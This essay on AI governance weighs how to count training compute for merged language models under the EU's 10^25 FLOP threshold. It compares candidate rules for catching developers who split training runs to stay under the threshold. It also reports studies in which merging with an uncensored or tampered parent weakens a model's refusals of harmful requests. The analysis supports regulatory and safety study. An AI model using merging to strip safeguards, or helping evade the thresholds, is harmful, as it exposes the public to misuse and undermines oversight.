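Suppose that n parents share a base model, and that each adds further training worth a fraction s of the base's compute. Relative to a single parent, the two counts are

$$\frac{C_{\text{naive}}}{C_{\text{parent}}} = n \qquad\qquad \frac{C_{\text{distinct}}}{C_{\text{parent}}} = \frac{1 + ns}{1 + s}$$

The naive sum always makes a merge of n such parents look like n times as much training as one of them, whatever the parents learned separately. The distinct count rises only as far as the parents' training differs. For some of the merges so far, counting pretraining and the separate training but no training after the merge, the ratios are:

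| Merge | Naive sum, relative to the largest parent | Distinct compute, relative to the largest parent |
|---|---|---|
| Two community fine-tunes (1% each) | 2 | 1.01 |
| Twelve community fine-tunes (1% each) | 12 | 1.11 |
| Two memory models from *MEMO* | 2 | 1.00 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with the original as fourth parent | 3.8 | 1.11 |
| FlexOlmo with eight experts | 8 | 1.33 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, eight experts and half the compute on the seed | 8 | 1.78 |
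| A 4×10^24 FLOP base split into two pieces of 4×10^24 each | 2 | 1.5 |

A merge of twelve community fine-tunes draws on about 11% more training than any one of them. An average gain below 1%, like the one Hitit and colleagues found, is plausible for that much extra training, but would be very hard to explain if the merge were equivalent to a model trained with twelve times the compute. For community merges, then, adding up the parents' compute gives a total that is too high by a factor of roughly the number of parents.

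In planned splits, the pieces differ in much more of their training, so merging them can add more capability. The naive sum is still too high when many pieces share a base. For the eight-expert FlexOlmo, it gives eight times as much training as for one expert, when the true figure is 1.33 times.

Shared training also makes the parents compatible. Parents that were pretrained separately have the most distinct compute between them, but ordinary averaging preserves almost none of its benefit. Branch-Train-Merge reports perplexities in the thousands for such merges. The distinct count can therefore be much too high for merges of unrelated models. It is accurate only if everything in the parents' training reaches the merged model, so it works better as an upper bound than as a prediction.

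### Can a merge beat its distinct compute?

If distinct compute were an upper bound, no merge could do better than a single model trained with the same total. The strongest evidence against this comes from a larger experiment in *Branch-Train-Merge*. Li and colleagues trained 64 experts on 64 kinds of text, and the ensemble did about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 2.5 times as many GPU-hours. The advantage grew with the number of domains. *Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge*, a follow-up that sorts the text into domains automatically, supports the same conclusion. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) summarises the follow-up as showing that small experts match ordinary models of the same size with vastly less compute.

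A factor of 2.5 would be a serious problem for the distinct count. A developer could use 8×10^24 FLOP, stay below the EU's threshold and get a model as good as one trained with 2×10^25. But there are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to merged models near the threshold.

The 64 experts were an ensemble with 22.4 billion parameters in total, so the gain didn't come from merging weights into one model of the original size. Some of the saving came from reduced communication, which lowers GPU-hours but not FLOP. In the eight-expert test, training 1.3-billion-parameter experts separately was 33% faster for the same number of updates. Each of the 64 experts was also tiny by current standards, at about 350 million parameters.

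More importantly, the advantage disappeared when other researchers tried Branch-Train-Merge on 7-billion-parameter models. In Shi and colleagues' test, the ensemble scored 43.4 and joint training with the same compute scored 46.3. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also measured 43.4 for an ensemble of their experts, compared with 44.5 for a single ordinary model. The single model had an extra stage of training, which slightly favoured it, but the results showed no sign of a 2.5-fold advantage.

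A newer result is harder to dismiss because it concerns a single model of more realistic quality. Shi and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and added mathematics and code experts. The merged model scored 52.8, a gain of 9.7 points over the checkpoint. The released OLMo 2, which continued ordinary training from the same checkpoint with equal training compute, scored 49.8, a gain of 6.7 points.

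But the merged model was larger and took 2.5 times as much compute to run, so the test doesn't separate the effect of merging from the effect of size. The training in question also used only about 150 billion tokens, on top of 4 trillion. Even if merging made that training worth twice as much, the model's distinct compute would be too low by less than 4%, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows.

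Distinct compute is therefore a fair but not strict upper bound for planned splits. Plain averages fall well below it, and the best mixture-of-experts designs slightly exceed it. A developer who split most of a run and combined the pieces with a design like FlexOlmo's might exceed it by more, since the split part, where merging helps, would then be most of the total compute. Nobody has published such a test near 10^25 FLOP.

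## Are community merges harmless?

Most community merges are probably only slightly more dangerous than the models anyone can already download. Some comply with harmful requests that a safer model would refuse, but this depends much more on which parents were merged than on how much compute trained them.

### What a merge adds to what is already public

People often judge a release like this by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework around this idea for models with public weights. If a model only gives advice that anyone could find with a search engine, its marginal risk is low even when the advice is dangerous.

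*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. An analyst specifies a threat, works out the risk and the defences that exist without the model, shows what the model adds, asks how hard that addition is to defend against, and states the uncertainties. For a merge, the threat might be a scammer who wants fluent phishing emails. The scammer can already download both parents, and spam filters work the same way whichever model wrote the email. The merge therefore adds only what it does better than its parents, which is usually very little. Deleting the merge wouldn't achieve much, because anyone with the recipe can repeat it in minutes.

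This argument is good but not conclusive, because a lack of evidence that merges add risk is weaker than evidence that they don't. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides some direct evidence from merging the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own base model, at shares from 10% to 90%. Scores on a toxicity test got worse as the base's share grew, so the merges lost some of their safety training. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper calls the public base model a "Safety Floor" and argues that a merge with it is at least as safe as the base alone.

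The flat knowledge scores support the case for harmlessness better than the floor argument does. A raw base model often follows instructions badly, which makes it harder to misuse. A merge could keep the chat model's ability to follow instructions but lose some of its refusals, which would make it more useful to a criminal than either parent. The floor argument also covers only merges between a model and its own base. *Model Merging* gives the example of combining a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get one that codes in Japanese. Someone could similarly combine one parent's skill with another's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

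### What people use merges for

There seem to be no published figures on what people use merged models for. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that open-weight models in general are hard to study because people run them on their own computers. The names, model cards and leaderboard entries of merges suggest that their makers built them for chat, storytelling, role-play and benchmark scores, but users may have other purposes.

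Merges that advertise a lack of safeguards are easier to count. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face that found 12,360 repositories associated with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 178 malicious datasets and 547 merges. Merges were about 4% of the total, so someone who wants an uncensored model has many other options.

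If Hugging Face has about 10,000 public merges, 547 would be roughly one in twenty. The true share could be higher, because the search relied on keywords and known producers' accounts. It could easily miss a merge with an uncensored grandparent if the merge's name didn't indicate it.

Uncensored models behave differently from unmodified ones, and people build software on them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts on average, while 20 modified models complied with substantially more. The prompts covered topics such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. The 2026 search also found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended an uncensored model, though that figure doesn't separate merges from other uncensored models.

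None of this research traces a real-world harm to a particular community merge. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) comes closest, but it covers uncensored models in cybercrime generally. An incident database or police file could still contain a case involving a merge, but it would be hard to recognise because a scam victim usually can't tell which model wrote the email.

### When one parent doesn't refuse

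The best-known early study, by Hammoud and colleagues (2024), is subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". They merged models, gave the merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts and used another model to classify the replies. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that one misaligned parent can compromise a merge with safe ones. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) says the study also found that merges could be badly misaligned even when every parent was safe. If so, hobbyists couldn't ensure a safe merge just by choosing safe parents.

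Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They merged each of three chat models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately with a mathematics fine-tune and an uncensored one. They used four merging methods at five strengths, which produced 120 merges. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two separate judging models agreed that it was.

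Merging in the uncensored parent raised compliance, as expected. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 17%. At the highest strength, compliance averaged 61% and 54% across the methods. But adding a single fine-tune's changes at full strength by task arithmetic reproduces that fine-tune, so those figures partly measure the uncensored parent itself. At a strength of 0.6, which gives a real blend, Qwen complied with 46% and Llama with 31%. Qwen's score on grade-school mathematics stayed at 80%, so the merged model refused less often but kept that skill.

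The mathematics parent didn't weaken either of these two models. Compliance fell to as little as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored copyright requests. But Mistral-7B complied with 48% of the requests before merging, and merging it with either the mathematics parent or the uncensored one raised that to between 51% and 65%. A harmless parent can therefore make a model less safe if its safety training was weak to begin with. This can sometimes happen with a stronger model too. Merging Qwen with a fine-tune on general instructions raised compliance from 20% to 28%.

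The merging method made almost no difference. For a given parent and strength, compliance rates varied by at most 3.5 percentage points across the four methods. Labels were a poor guide to how often a model would comply. One fine-tune whose maker had tried to remove its refusals complied with only 21% of the requests, about the same as the ordinary Qwen. Another complied with 63%, and merging it with Qwen gave a model that complied with 47%.

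The last two numbers support the marginal-risk argument. The merge was less safe than Qwen but safer than its uncensored parent, which anyone could download. A criminal would presumably choose the parent, so the merge is more likely to harm a user who wanted a storytelling model and didn't know about the parent.

These figures only cover plain requests. Ma and colleagues found that a low score on them doesn't predict how well a merge resists deliberate attempts to get around its refusals. Other researchers have shown that a tampered parent can compromise a merge even when the parent looks safe on its own. Hitit and colleagues warn that combining models of unknown origin can amplify their faults, including misinformation and privacy risks.

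### Two parents with safety training

Merging can also damage safety skills when both parents have them. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model. They trained one to rate how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguises them. Then they merged the two with equal weight.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
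|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models still refused harmful requests but lost the ability to grade prompts. Even the best merge graded prompts less accurately than random guessing, which would get 25% right. This seems to be mainly because refusal training changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as grading training did, so its changes dominated the merge. Refusal training had also used about 29 times as many examples. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, about as many as the grading model had used, three of the four merging methods still lost the grading skill.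 DARE with TIES kept a little more of it, with 20.0% of grades correct, but refused only 29.2% of the harmful requests.

A regulator might not mind the first result, since a model that refuses too much is mostly an annoyance. But a hospital that merged such models to sort requests by risk would lose that skill, and testing only refusals wouldn't reveal the loss. The experiment used a single 1-billion-parameter model, so larger models may cope better.

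Song and Zheng point out that merging arithmetic can add safety training as well as remove it. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the fine-tuned model with the model it came from restored some of the lost safety while improving performance on the new task. Roy and colleagues report better safety scores on five model families with a method that limits changes to the safety training.

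Such repairs don't always work. Ma and colleagues filtered one uncensored parent's changes before merging, which cut Qwen's compliance from 46% to 18%. With the other uncensored parent, the same filter only cut compliance from 47% to 45%. Hobbyists can use merging to make a model safer, but they would have to test the result to know whether it worked.

### Can a maker stop others from merging a model?

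A model's maker can try to release weights that work alone and fail in a merge. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, do this during fine-tuning. Averaging two fine-tunes halves the changes that each one made to the base, so they train the model to be accurate when its changes have full strength and inaccurate at other strengths. If $L(s)$ is the loss with the changes scaled by $s$, the training minimises

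$$L(1) - c \, L(s), \qquad s \neq 1$$

where the program picks $s$ at random at each step, and $c$ sets the importance of failing at the wrong strength. (The researchers also weight the second term so that small values of $s$ count enough.)

The main tests of the method used adapters for image classifiers. Protected adapters were as accurate alone as ordinary ones, at 88.1% on average. Merging one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by task arithmetic gave an average accuracy of 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when none was protected. The original model got 42.5% without any adapter, so the merge with a protected adapter was worse than no fine-tuning. Accuracy also collapsed in a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems.

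Two older protections did badly in the same tests. PaRaMS left the merge at 48.3%, the same as no protection, and Merge-Lock ruined the adapters before they were merged, leaving them with an average of 6.3%. The comparison is a little unfair because both were designed for full models, not adapters.

Someone with suitable data could undo part of the damage. Further training brought a protected merge to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% for an unprotected one. The method also assumes that all the parents share a base model, and nobody has tested it on very large language models.

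Even a perfect version would do little about unsafe merges, because only the parent's maker can apply it. People who publish uncensored models have no obvious reason to use it, and a developer who splits training to evade a threshold would leave it out. The thousands of models already online don't have it. It also breaks harmless merges as thoroughly as harmful ones.

### Does the harm grow with the parents' compute?

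If summed compute tracked lost refusals, merges with the same total should comply with harmful requests about equally often. Three of Ma and colleagues' merges, all at a strength of 0.6, show that they don't. The compute figures use the 6PD formula with 18 trillion training tokens:

| Merge | Naive sum | Distinct compute | Harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and an uncensored fine-tune | 1.5×10^24 | 7.6×10^23 | 46% |
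| Qwen2.5-7B and a mathematics fine-tune | 1.5×10^24 | 7.6×10^23 | about 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and a mathematics fine-tune | 3.0×10^24 | 1.5×10^24 | 14% |

The first two merges have the same totals, but one complied more than four times as often as the other. The third took twice as much compute as the first and complied less than a third as often. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the distinct count would catch only the 14-billion-parameter merge, which kept its refusals, and miss the 7-billion-parameter merge that lost them. The naive sum would catch all three at that threshold, but neither count would catch any at the EU's threshold.

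Three merges are a small sample, and the larger model is still small by current standards. But the reason for the pattern applies to models of any size. Refusals come from post-training, which uses a tiny share of the compute, and a maker can lose them by choosing one bad parent.

Still, one reason to worry more about the larger merge is that its refusals may not last once the weights are public. Users can modify the model without its developer's oversight, and a later fine-tune may remove the refusals. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already fine-tuned numerous open models to disable their safeguards, and calls the technical protections for such models immature. A small merge with no refusals can help write a scam, but it can't competently help with tasks beyond its abilities.

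For the most serious harms, then, capability matters more than refusals, and a compute trigger makes some sense as a first filter for capability, but not as a filter for lost refusals. To catch the uncensored 7-billion-parameter merge on the distinct count, a regulator would have to lower the threshold below 7.6×10^23 FLOP. That lower threshold would also catch the mathematics merge and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B that both merges came from.

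## Which rules could spare community merges and still catch split training?

At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a rule that counts each training run in a merge's ancestry once spares ordinary community merges and catches a developer who trains one large model in pieces. It works better alongside a test of who trained the parents. Counting only new compute also spares hobbyists, but it misses every case of split training.

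### Seven cases

A good rule should leave the first five cases alone:

- two fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with a naive sum of 1.4×10^24 FLOP
- a fourth-generation merge of 16 such fine-tunes (1.15×10^25)
- two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (1.26×10^25)
- TNG's three-parent R1T2 Chimera
- a laboratory's average of 20 checkpoints from one 8-billion-parameter run (1.4×10^25)

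If only pretraining is counted, the Chimera's naive sum is 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went into training after pretraining. If so, each of the two R1 parents took about 4.1×10^24 FLOP, and the naive sum rises to 1.15×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The distinct count is only about 4×10^24 FLOP, plus the compute used to update R1.

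The other two cases are splits. In one, a developer trains a base and two branches with 4×10^24 FLOP each and merges the branches. Each branch takes 8×10^24 FLOP including the base, and the merge has a distinct count of 1.2×10^25 FLOP. In the other, one company trains the base and the first branch, and a partner trains the second branch.

### Counting each training run once

The test is whether a merge's distinct compute, which counts training shared by its parents only once, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In an average of checkpoints, for example, each checkpoint adds only the training since the previous one. Erben and colleagues recommend this count in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They warn that counting every parent in full overstates what merging achieves, and that compute rules can steer developers away from useful techniques. The July 2025 guidelines don't tell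 developers to count compute this way, although the group of experts behind the study gave input on them.

The regulator has to know which pretraining runs a merge descends from and how much compute each one took. The fine-tunes matter much less. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of compute that adds up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. If each fine-tune adds 1% to the base, it takes 25 of them to reach 20% of the total. Most hobbyists would therefore only have to identify the base.

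Erben and colleagues recommend an exception for mixture-of-experts models assembled from existing models. These would count as the largest parent's compute instead of the sum, because such a mixture mostly reuses its parents' abilities. A mixture of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. The exception would also let the developer who splits training escape the rule, since the larger branch has only 8×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but they saw no evidence that it would be worthwhile. FlexOlmo is some evidence that it might be, since it beat joint training at equal compute by assembling experts. A rule meant to catch split training shouldn't include the exception.

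Even without it, the distinct count catches some merges it should spare. A hobbyist who combined Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B would slightly exceed the threshold, because the two models come from separate pretraining runs. Nothing suggests that the result would be much better than the larger parent.

### When ancestry records are missing

Many models on Hugging Face don't name their parents. If a rule counted every parent in full when records were missing, the distinct count would equal the naive sum for the people with the least information.

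One remedy is the knowledge condition from the Commission's April 2025 draft, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* summarises. Applied to merges, it would spare makers who couldn't reasonably be expected to know that the total training compute was above the threshold. This would separate community merges from split training fairly well, because a developer who trained the pieces knows how long they were trained, while a hobbyist often can't find that out for a base model. But it would reward makers for not asking, so they should at least have to read the parents' model cards.

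Comparing weights can also fill gaps in what is known about two models' origins. Anyone with both files can check in minutes whether the models are similar enough to share a base. If a plain average of the two works at all, they almost certainly do. The rule could let the maker of a merge assume a shared base and count its training once, unless there is evidence against it.

### Counting by who did the training

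A second kind of rule adds up only the training that whoever made the merge did, paid for, or arranged with partners who planned to combine the results. It excludes the training behind strangers' published models, so a hobbyist's total is almost zero, while the total for the developer that split its training is 1.2×10^25.

Taken literally, this ignores too much. Someone could download a base trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, add 3×10^24 of their own training, and report only the 3×10^24. A better version counts the largest parent in full, whoever trained it, and applies the test of who did the training only to the rest:

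$$C = C_{\text{largest}} + \sum_{r \in P} F_r$$

C_largest is the distinct total of the largest parent, and F_r is the compute of run r. P contains the other runs in the ancestry that the maker carried out, or that a partner carried out under a common plan. A merge of two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes then comes to 6.3×10^24 FLOP. A hobbyist's merge of the two Qwen3 models comes to about 7.1×10^24, below the threshold, because Alibaba trained both models and only the larger one's total counts. A hobbyist's merge can therefore exceed the threshold only if one of its parents already does. The split developer's total is 1.2×10^25, from 8×10^24 for one branch and 4×10^24 for the other.

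The regulator needs to know who trained the parents, and for two companies it also needs evidence that they worked together.

#### The comparison with cash deposits

American banking law already adds up transactions this way. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must treat several deposits on one business day as a single transaction if they know the deposits are by or for the same person. A separate law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, a practice called structuring.

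The bank can apply its rule knowing only the amounts and the person. To convict someone of the crime, prosecutors must also prove purpose, which is harder. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had deliberately split up his payments, because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew splitting them was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove that knowledge later the same year.

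A compute rule should follow the bank's version and require the regulator to show only that developers planned to combine the separately trained pieces. Developers have honest reasons to split training. Branch-Train-Merge reduces communication between chips, and FlexOlmo lets organisations keep their data private. If the regulator had to prove an intention to evade the rule, it would miss developers who split a run for those reasons and ended up with the same model.

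The comparison with cash reporting fails in several ways. Dollars add up exactly, but two 8×10^24 FLOP branches together contain only 1.2×10^25 FLOP of distinct training, and a plain average of them may be worse than a single model trained with that much. Nobody sees a merge on a private computer the way a bank teller sees a deposit. A merge can also happen years after the training, and because model files can be copied, the person who does it may have no connection to the developers. Finally, a bank that reports too much does little harm because a cash report is just a form, while a compute rule that counts too much can impose the duties of a large AI company on a hobbyist.

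#### Proving a common plan

If a single developer trained both branches, the regulator doesn't need to prove a plan, only that the same developer trained them, which company records and cloud bills show. If two developers were involved, it would look for evidence of a plan in contracts, payments or messages.

The weights can also provide evidence of coordination. If a partner's branch descends from an unpublished base, the partner must have got that base from its developer, unless someone leaked or stole it. Similarity between the branches doesn't show coordination when the base was public, because strangers could have trained them independently.

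An open invitation is harder to judge. A developer might publish a base model with instructions for training compatible experts, and a dozen organisations might respond without signing anything. The Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of its model. The same approach would make the developer, rather than the small contributors, responsible for the combined training compute.

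### Counting only new compute

The simplest rule counts only the compute added by the merge itself, so the regulator doesn't need to trace the parent models. It spares every ordinary merge but also misses all split training, because that training is finished before the merge. Also counting the developer's earlier training runs would fix this, but the rule would then depend on who did the training.

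Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose something in between for fine-tuning. They would count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they want to catch disguised retraining without tracking every small fine-tune. To find the cut-off, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that clearly improves a model. In the experiments they used, loss varied by about 1% through chance, so they took a 2% drop as the smallest clear improvement. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, compute must then grow by a factor of

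$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The Commission's one-third test for modifiers is more than twice as lenient as Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold. It also leaves open whether several small modifications add up, while they would add them. They don't discuss merging, but their rule extends to it fairly naturally. The fourth-generation merge contains 16 fine-tunes, each using about 1% of the base's compute, so together they just exceed 15%. Counting them raises the merge's total only from 7.2×10^23 to 8.4×10^23 FLOP, so nothing changes for its maker. In the split, each branch adds 100% of the base's compute, so both branches count.

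The cut-off is reasonable for finding disguised pretraining, but training that falls below it can still improve a model substantially. Erben and colleagues mention a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also note such exceptions.

### Lower thresholds for reused and expanded models

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a trained model to speed up the training of a new one can save up to about nine tenths of the compute. The techniques they consider include distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning, kickstarting and reincarnation. They suggest that the rules could cover a new model whenever the model it learned from is above the threshold, or that the threshold for models trained this way could be ten times lower, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

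Only the lower threshold would catch a developer who trains one branch to imitate the other instead of merging them, because the teacher's training took 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25. But the evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. In one of the paper's comparisons, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the other examples compare model sizes, not training compute.

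The paper also underestimates how many people a threshold of 10^24 would affect. Pistillo and Villalobos expect the number to be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above that level by the end of 2024, but that count leaves out people who reuse large models. They concede that reuse is cheap enough for the number to grow, since a team of six made one of their examples.

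They put the saving at 20–76% for model expansion, in which a developer uses a small trained model as part of a larger one and continues training. They suggest an EU threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP, or 2×10^24 to be cautious. The 76% figure comes from an experiment on an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models.

Frankenmerges resemble expanded models, but most of their makers skip the extra training assumed in estimates of how much compute expansion saves. A threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP for expanded models would catch even the broken merge that repeats 32 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. This lower threshold should therefore apply only when someone trains the expanded model further.

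The American half of these proposals was meant to improve President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order on taking office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes.

### Exempting weights that are already public

Another rule would exempt a merge if all its parents were public, and apply the naive sum otherwise. The regulator would need only the publication dates. This would spare every hobbyist who works with downloaded models, as well as the Chimera, because DeepSeek published all three parents. It wouldn't help a laboratory that averages its own unpublished checkpoints.

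A developer that splits training could also publish both branches to claim the exemption. A company that sells access to its models would be giving away its product by publishing them. But Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek already publish weights, so they would lose little.

A waiting period would make this less attractive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If a parent had to be public for a year before it counted as exempt, a developer who waited would fall behind by a factor of

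$$2^{12/9} \approx 2.5$$

Based on the figures in Branch-Train-Merge, splitting raises the possible total by a factor of at most 1.67, or 2.5 if the shared start is shorter. A year's wait would therefore cancel most or all of the gain. But the merged model could still be dangerous even if it was no longer among the best.

The exemption works better if it never covers a developer's own pieces. Even then, a developer could publish two matching branches and leave the merging to someone else. The duties should therefore begin when a developer publishes pieces it made to be combined, and strangers who later average the files would have no duties.

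### Exempting small actors

A spending test would apply the naive sum only to people who spent more than a set amount on the merge and its parents. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar floor. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and fine-tunes of those models that took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Those amounts would be much too high for the EU's threshold. Harned reports an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7–10 million. At that price, the split developer spends $8–12 million, and the partner who trains only the second branch spends about $3–4 million. A floor of $1 million would catch both splits. It would spare a hobbyist who spends a dollar or two renting a chip for a 70-billion-parameter merge. It would also spare the 8-billion-parameter run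 with 20 checkpoints, which cost about $500,000–700,000, but not a laboratory that averaged checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model.

The regulator needs invoices, and it has to add partners' spending together, or they could divide the bill so that each spends less than the floor. A fixed floor also becomes more lenient as compute gets cheaper. If prices halved three times, the split training would cost only $1–1.5 million. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that adding a cost condition to SB 1047 effectively raised its compute threshold over time.

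A revenue test is easier to check but less suited to the problem, because it spares hobbyists but also new companies that have raised a lot of money and haven't sold anything yet. A developer training its first large model could plausibly be such a company.

### Asking for a notice first

A rule could also add up the parents' training compute but impose lighter duties at first. The maker of a merge above the threshold would send the regulator a short notice naming the parents, their base models and the people who trained them. The full duties would apply only if the regulator asked for more within, say, 30 days. Under the current EU rules, a provider must meet the full duties from the start.

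If there are 10,000 public merges, the naive sum would require notices for about 1,000 to 3,000 of them, and most of those notices would be useless. The distinct count would require perhaps a few dozen, which a small office could read. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10–20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the current one would capture too many.

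A notice requirement would miss the many hobbyists who don't know about it and any dishonest developer who keeps quiet. But it would give honest developers an easy way to comply, and failure to send a notice would be much easier to prove than a secret plan.

### Testing what the merge can do

The last design applies the duties to any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities, whatever compute it used. It would treat a merge like any other model and could catch a small dangerous model that every compute rule misses. The regulator would need tests that developers can't game and someone to run the tests for hobbyists, who usually can't run them themselves.

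California's legislators tried something similar in an early draft of SB 1047. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. The legislators later replaced this test with the compute and cost figures.

For merges, the test could instead be whether the model scores much higher than its best parent. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, chance alone causes a typical error of about 2.2 points in the difference between two scores, so a five-point gain in a single comparison would be unlikely to come from chance. Most random merges of public fine-tunes would gain far less than that. Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge gained 25 points, yet it is a small model with no obvious dangers. A large gain is therefore a reason to look at a merge, but not enough to justify heavy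 duties.

Erben and colleagues suggest a more modest use for test results, as a reason for the regulator to investigate a model that does much better than its reported compute would predict. That would help catch developers who leave a branch out of their total.

### The results

The table shows each rule's outcome at 10^25 FLOP. The exemptions and the notice use the naive sum. The column for who did the training uses the version that always counts the largest parent.

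| Case | Each run once | Who did the training | New compute only | Public weights exempt | Spending below $1 million exempt | Notice first | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 8B fine-tunes | spares | spares | spares | spares | spares | spares | probably spares |
| Fourth-generation 8B merge | spares | spares | spares | spares | spares | notice only | probably spares |
| Two 70B fine-tunes | spares | spares | spares | spares | spares | notice only | probably spares |
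| R1T2 Chimera | spares | spares | spares | spares | spares | notice only | probably spares |
| 20 checkpoints of an 8B run | spares | spares | spares | catches | spares | notice only | probably spares |
| One developer, two branches | catches | catches | misses | catches, unless published | catches | notice, then duties | depends on the scores |
| Two cooperating developers | catches | catches, with proof of a plan | misses | catches, unless published | catches | notice, then duties | depends on the scores |

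The distinct count and the test of who did the training classify all seven cases correctly. The spending floor does too, but only because its threshold suits these examples.

The best combination of rules starts with the largest parent's distinct total and adds the other parents' separate training only if the maker or a partner did it. Makers should be able to assume a shared base when records are missing and the parents average well, and they should send a notice before any heavier duties begin. This would spare hobbyists unless a parent model is already above the threshold. It would miss strangers who merged two powerful public models and got something much more capable than either. The Commission could handle such a case individually, because it can already designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

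None of the seven rules covers models that work together without being merged. Harned describes a system in which six open models pass their answers to one another, and says it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat responses. Erben and colleagues would leave such ensembles out of cumulative compute because combining them changes no weights. A developer could keep two branches separate and run both, though that uses more compute for every answer.

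### The case for dropping compute thresholds

Some critics think improving the count is a waste of effort. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that no compute threshold stays appropriate for long. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. But if legislators raise it, they miss small models that have caught up with older large ones. His example is GPT-4, which 8-billion-parameter models matched on key benchmarks within 18 months. Letting a model reason longer before it answers improves it further without adding training compute.

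Pistillo and Villalobos quote two other critics. The researcher Sara Hooker objects that compute thresholds completely leave out many techniques that dramatically improve performance. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter objects that developers have an incentive to get below the threshold without making their models any less dangerous.

Ball also expects trouble from decentralised training, in which one run uses chips in several data centres. Unlike in split training, the developer still trains a single model, so a rule that counts compute per model gives the same total however many data centres are used. The objection is stronger against rules for individual data centres, such as proposals to make cloud companies identify their largest customers, because a developer could stay below the limit at each site.

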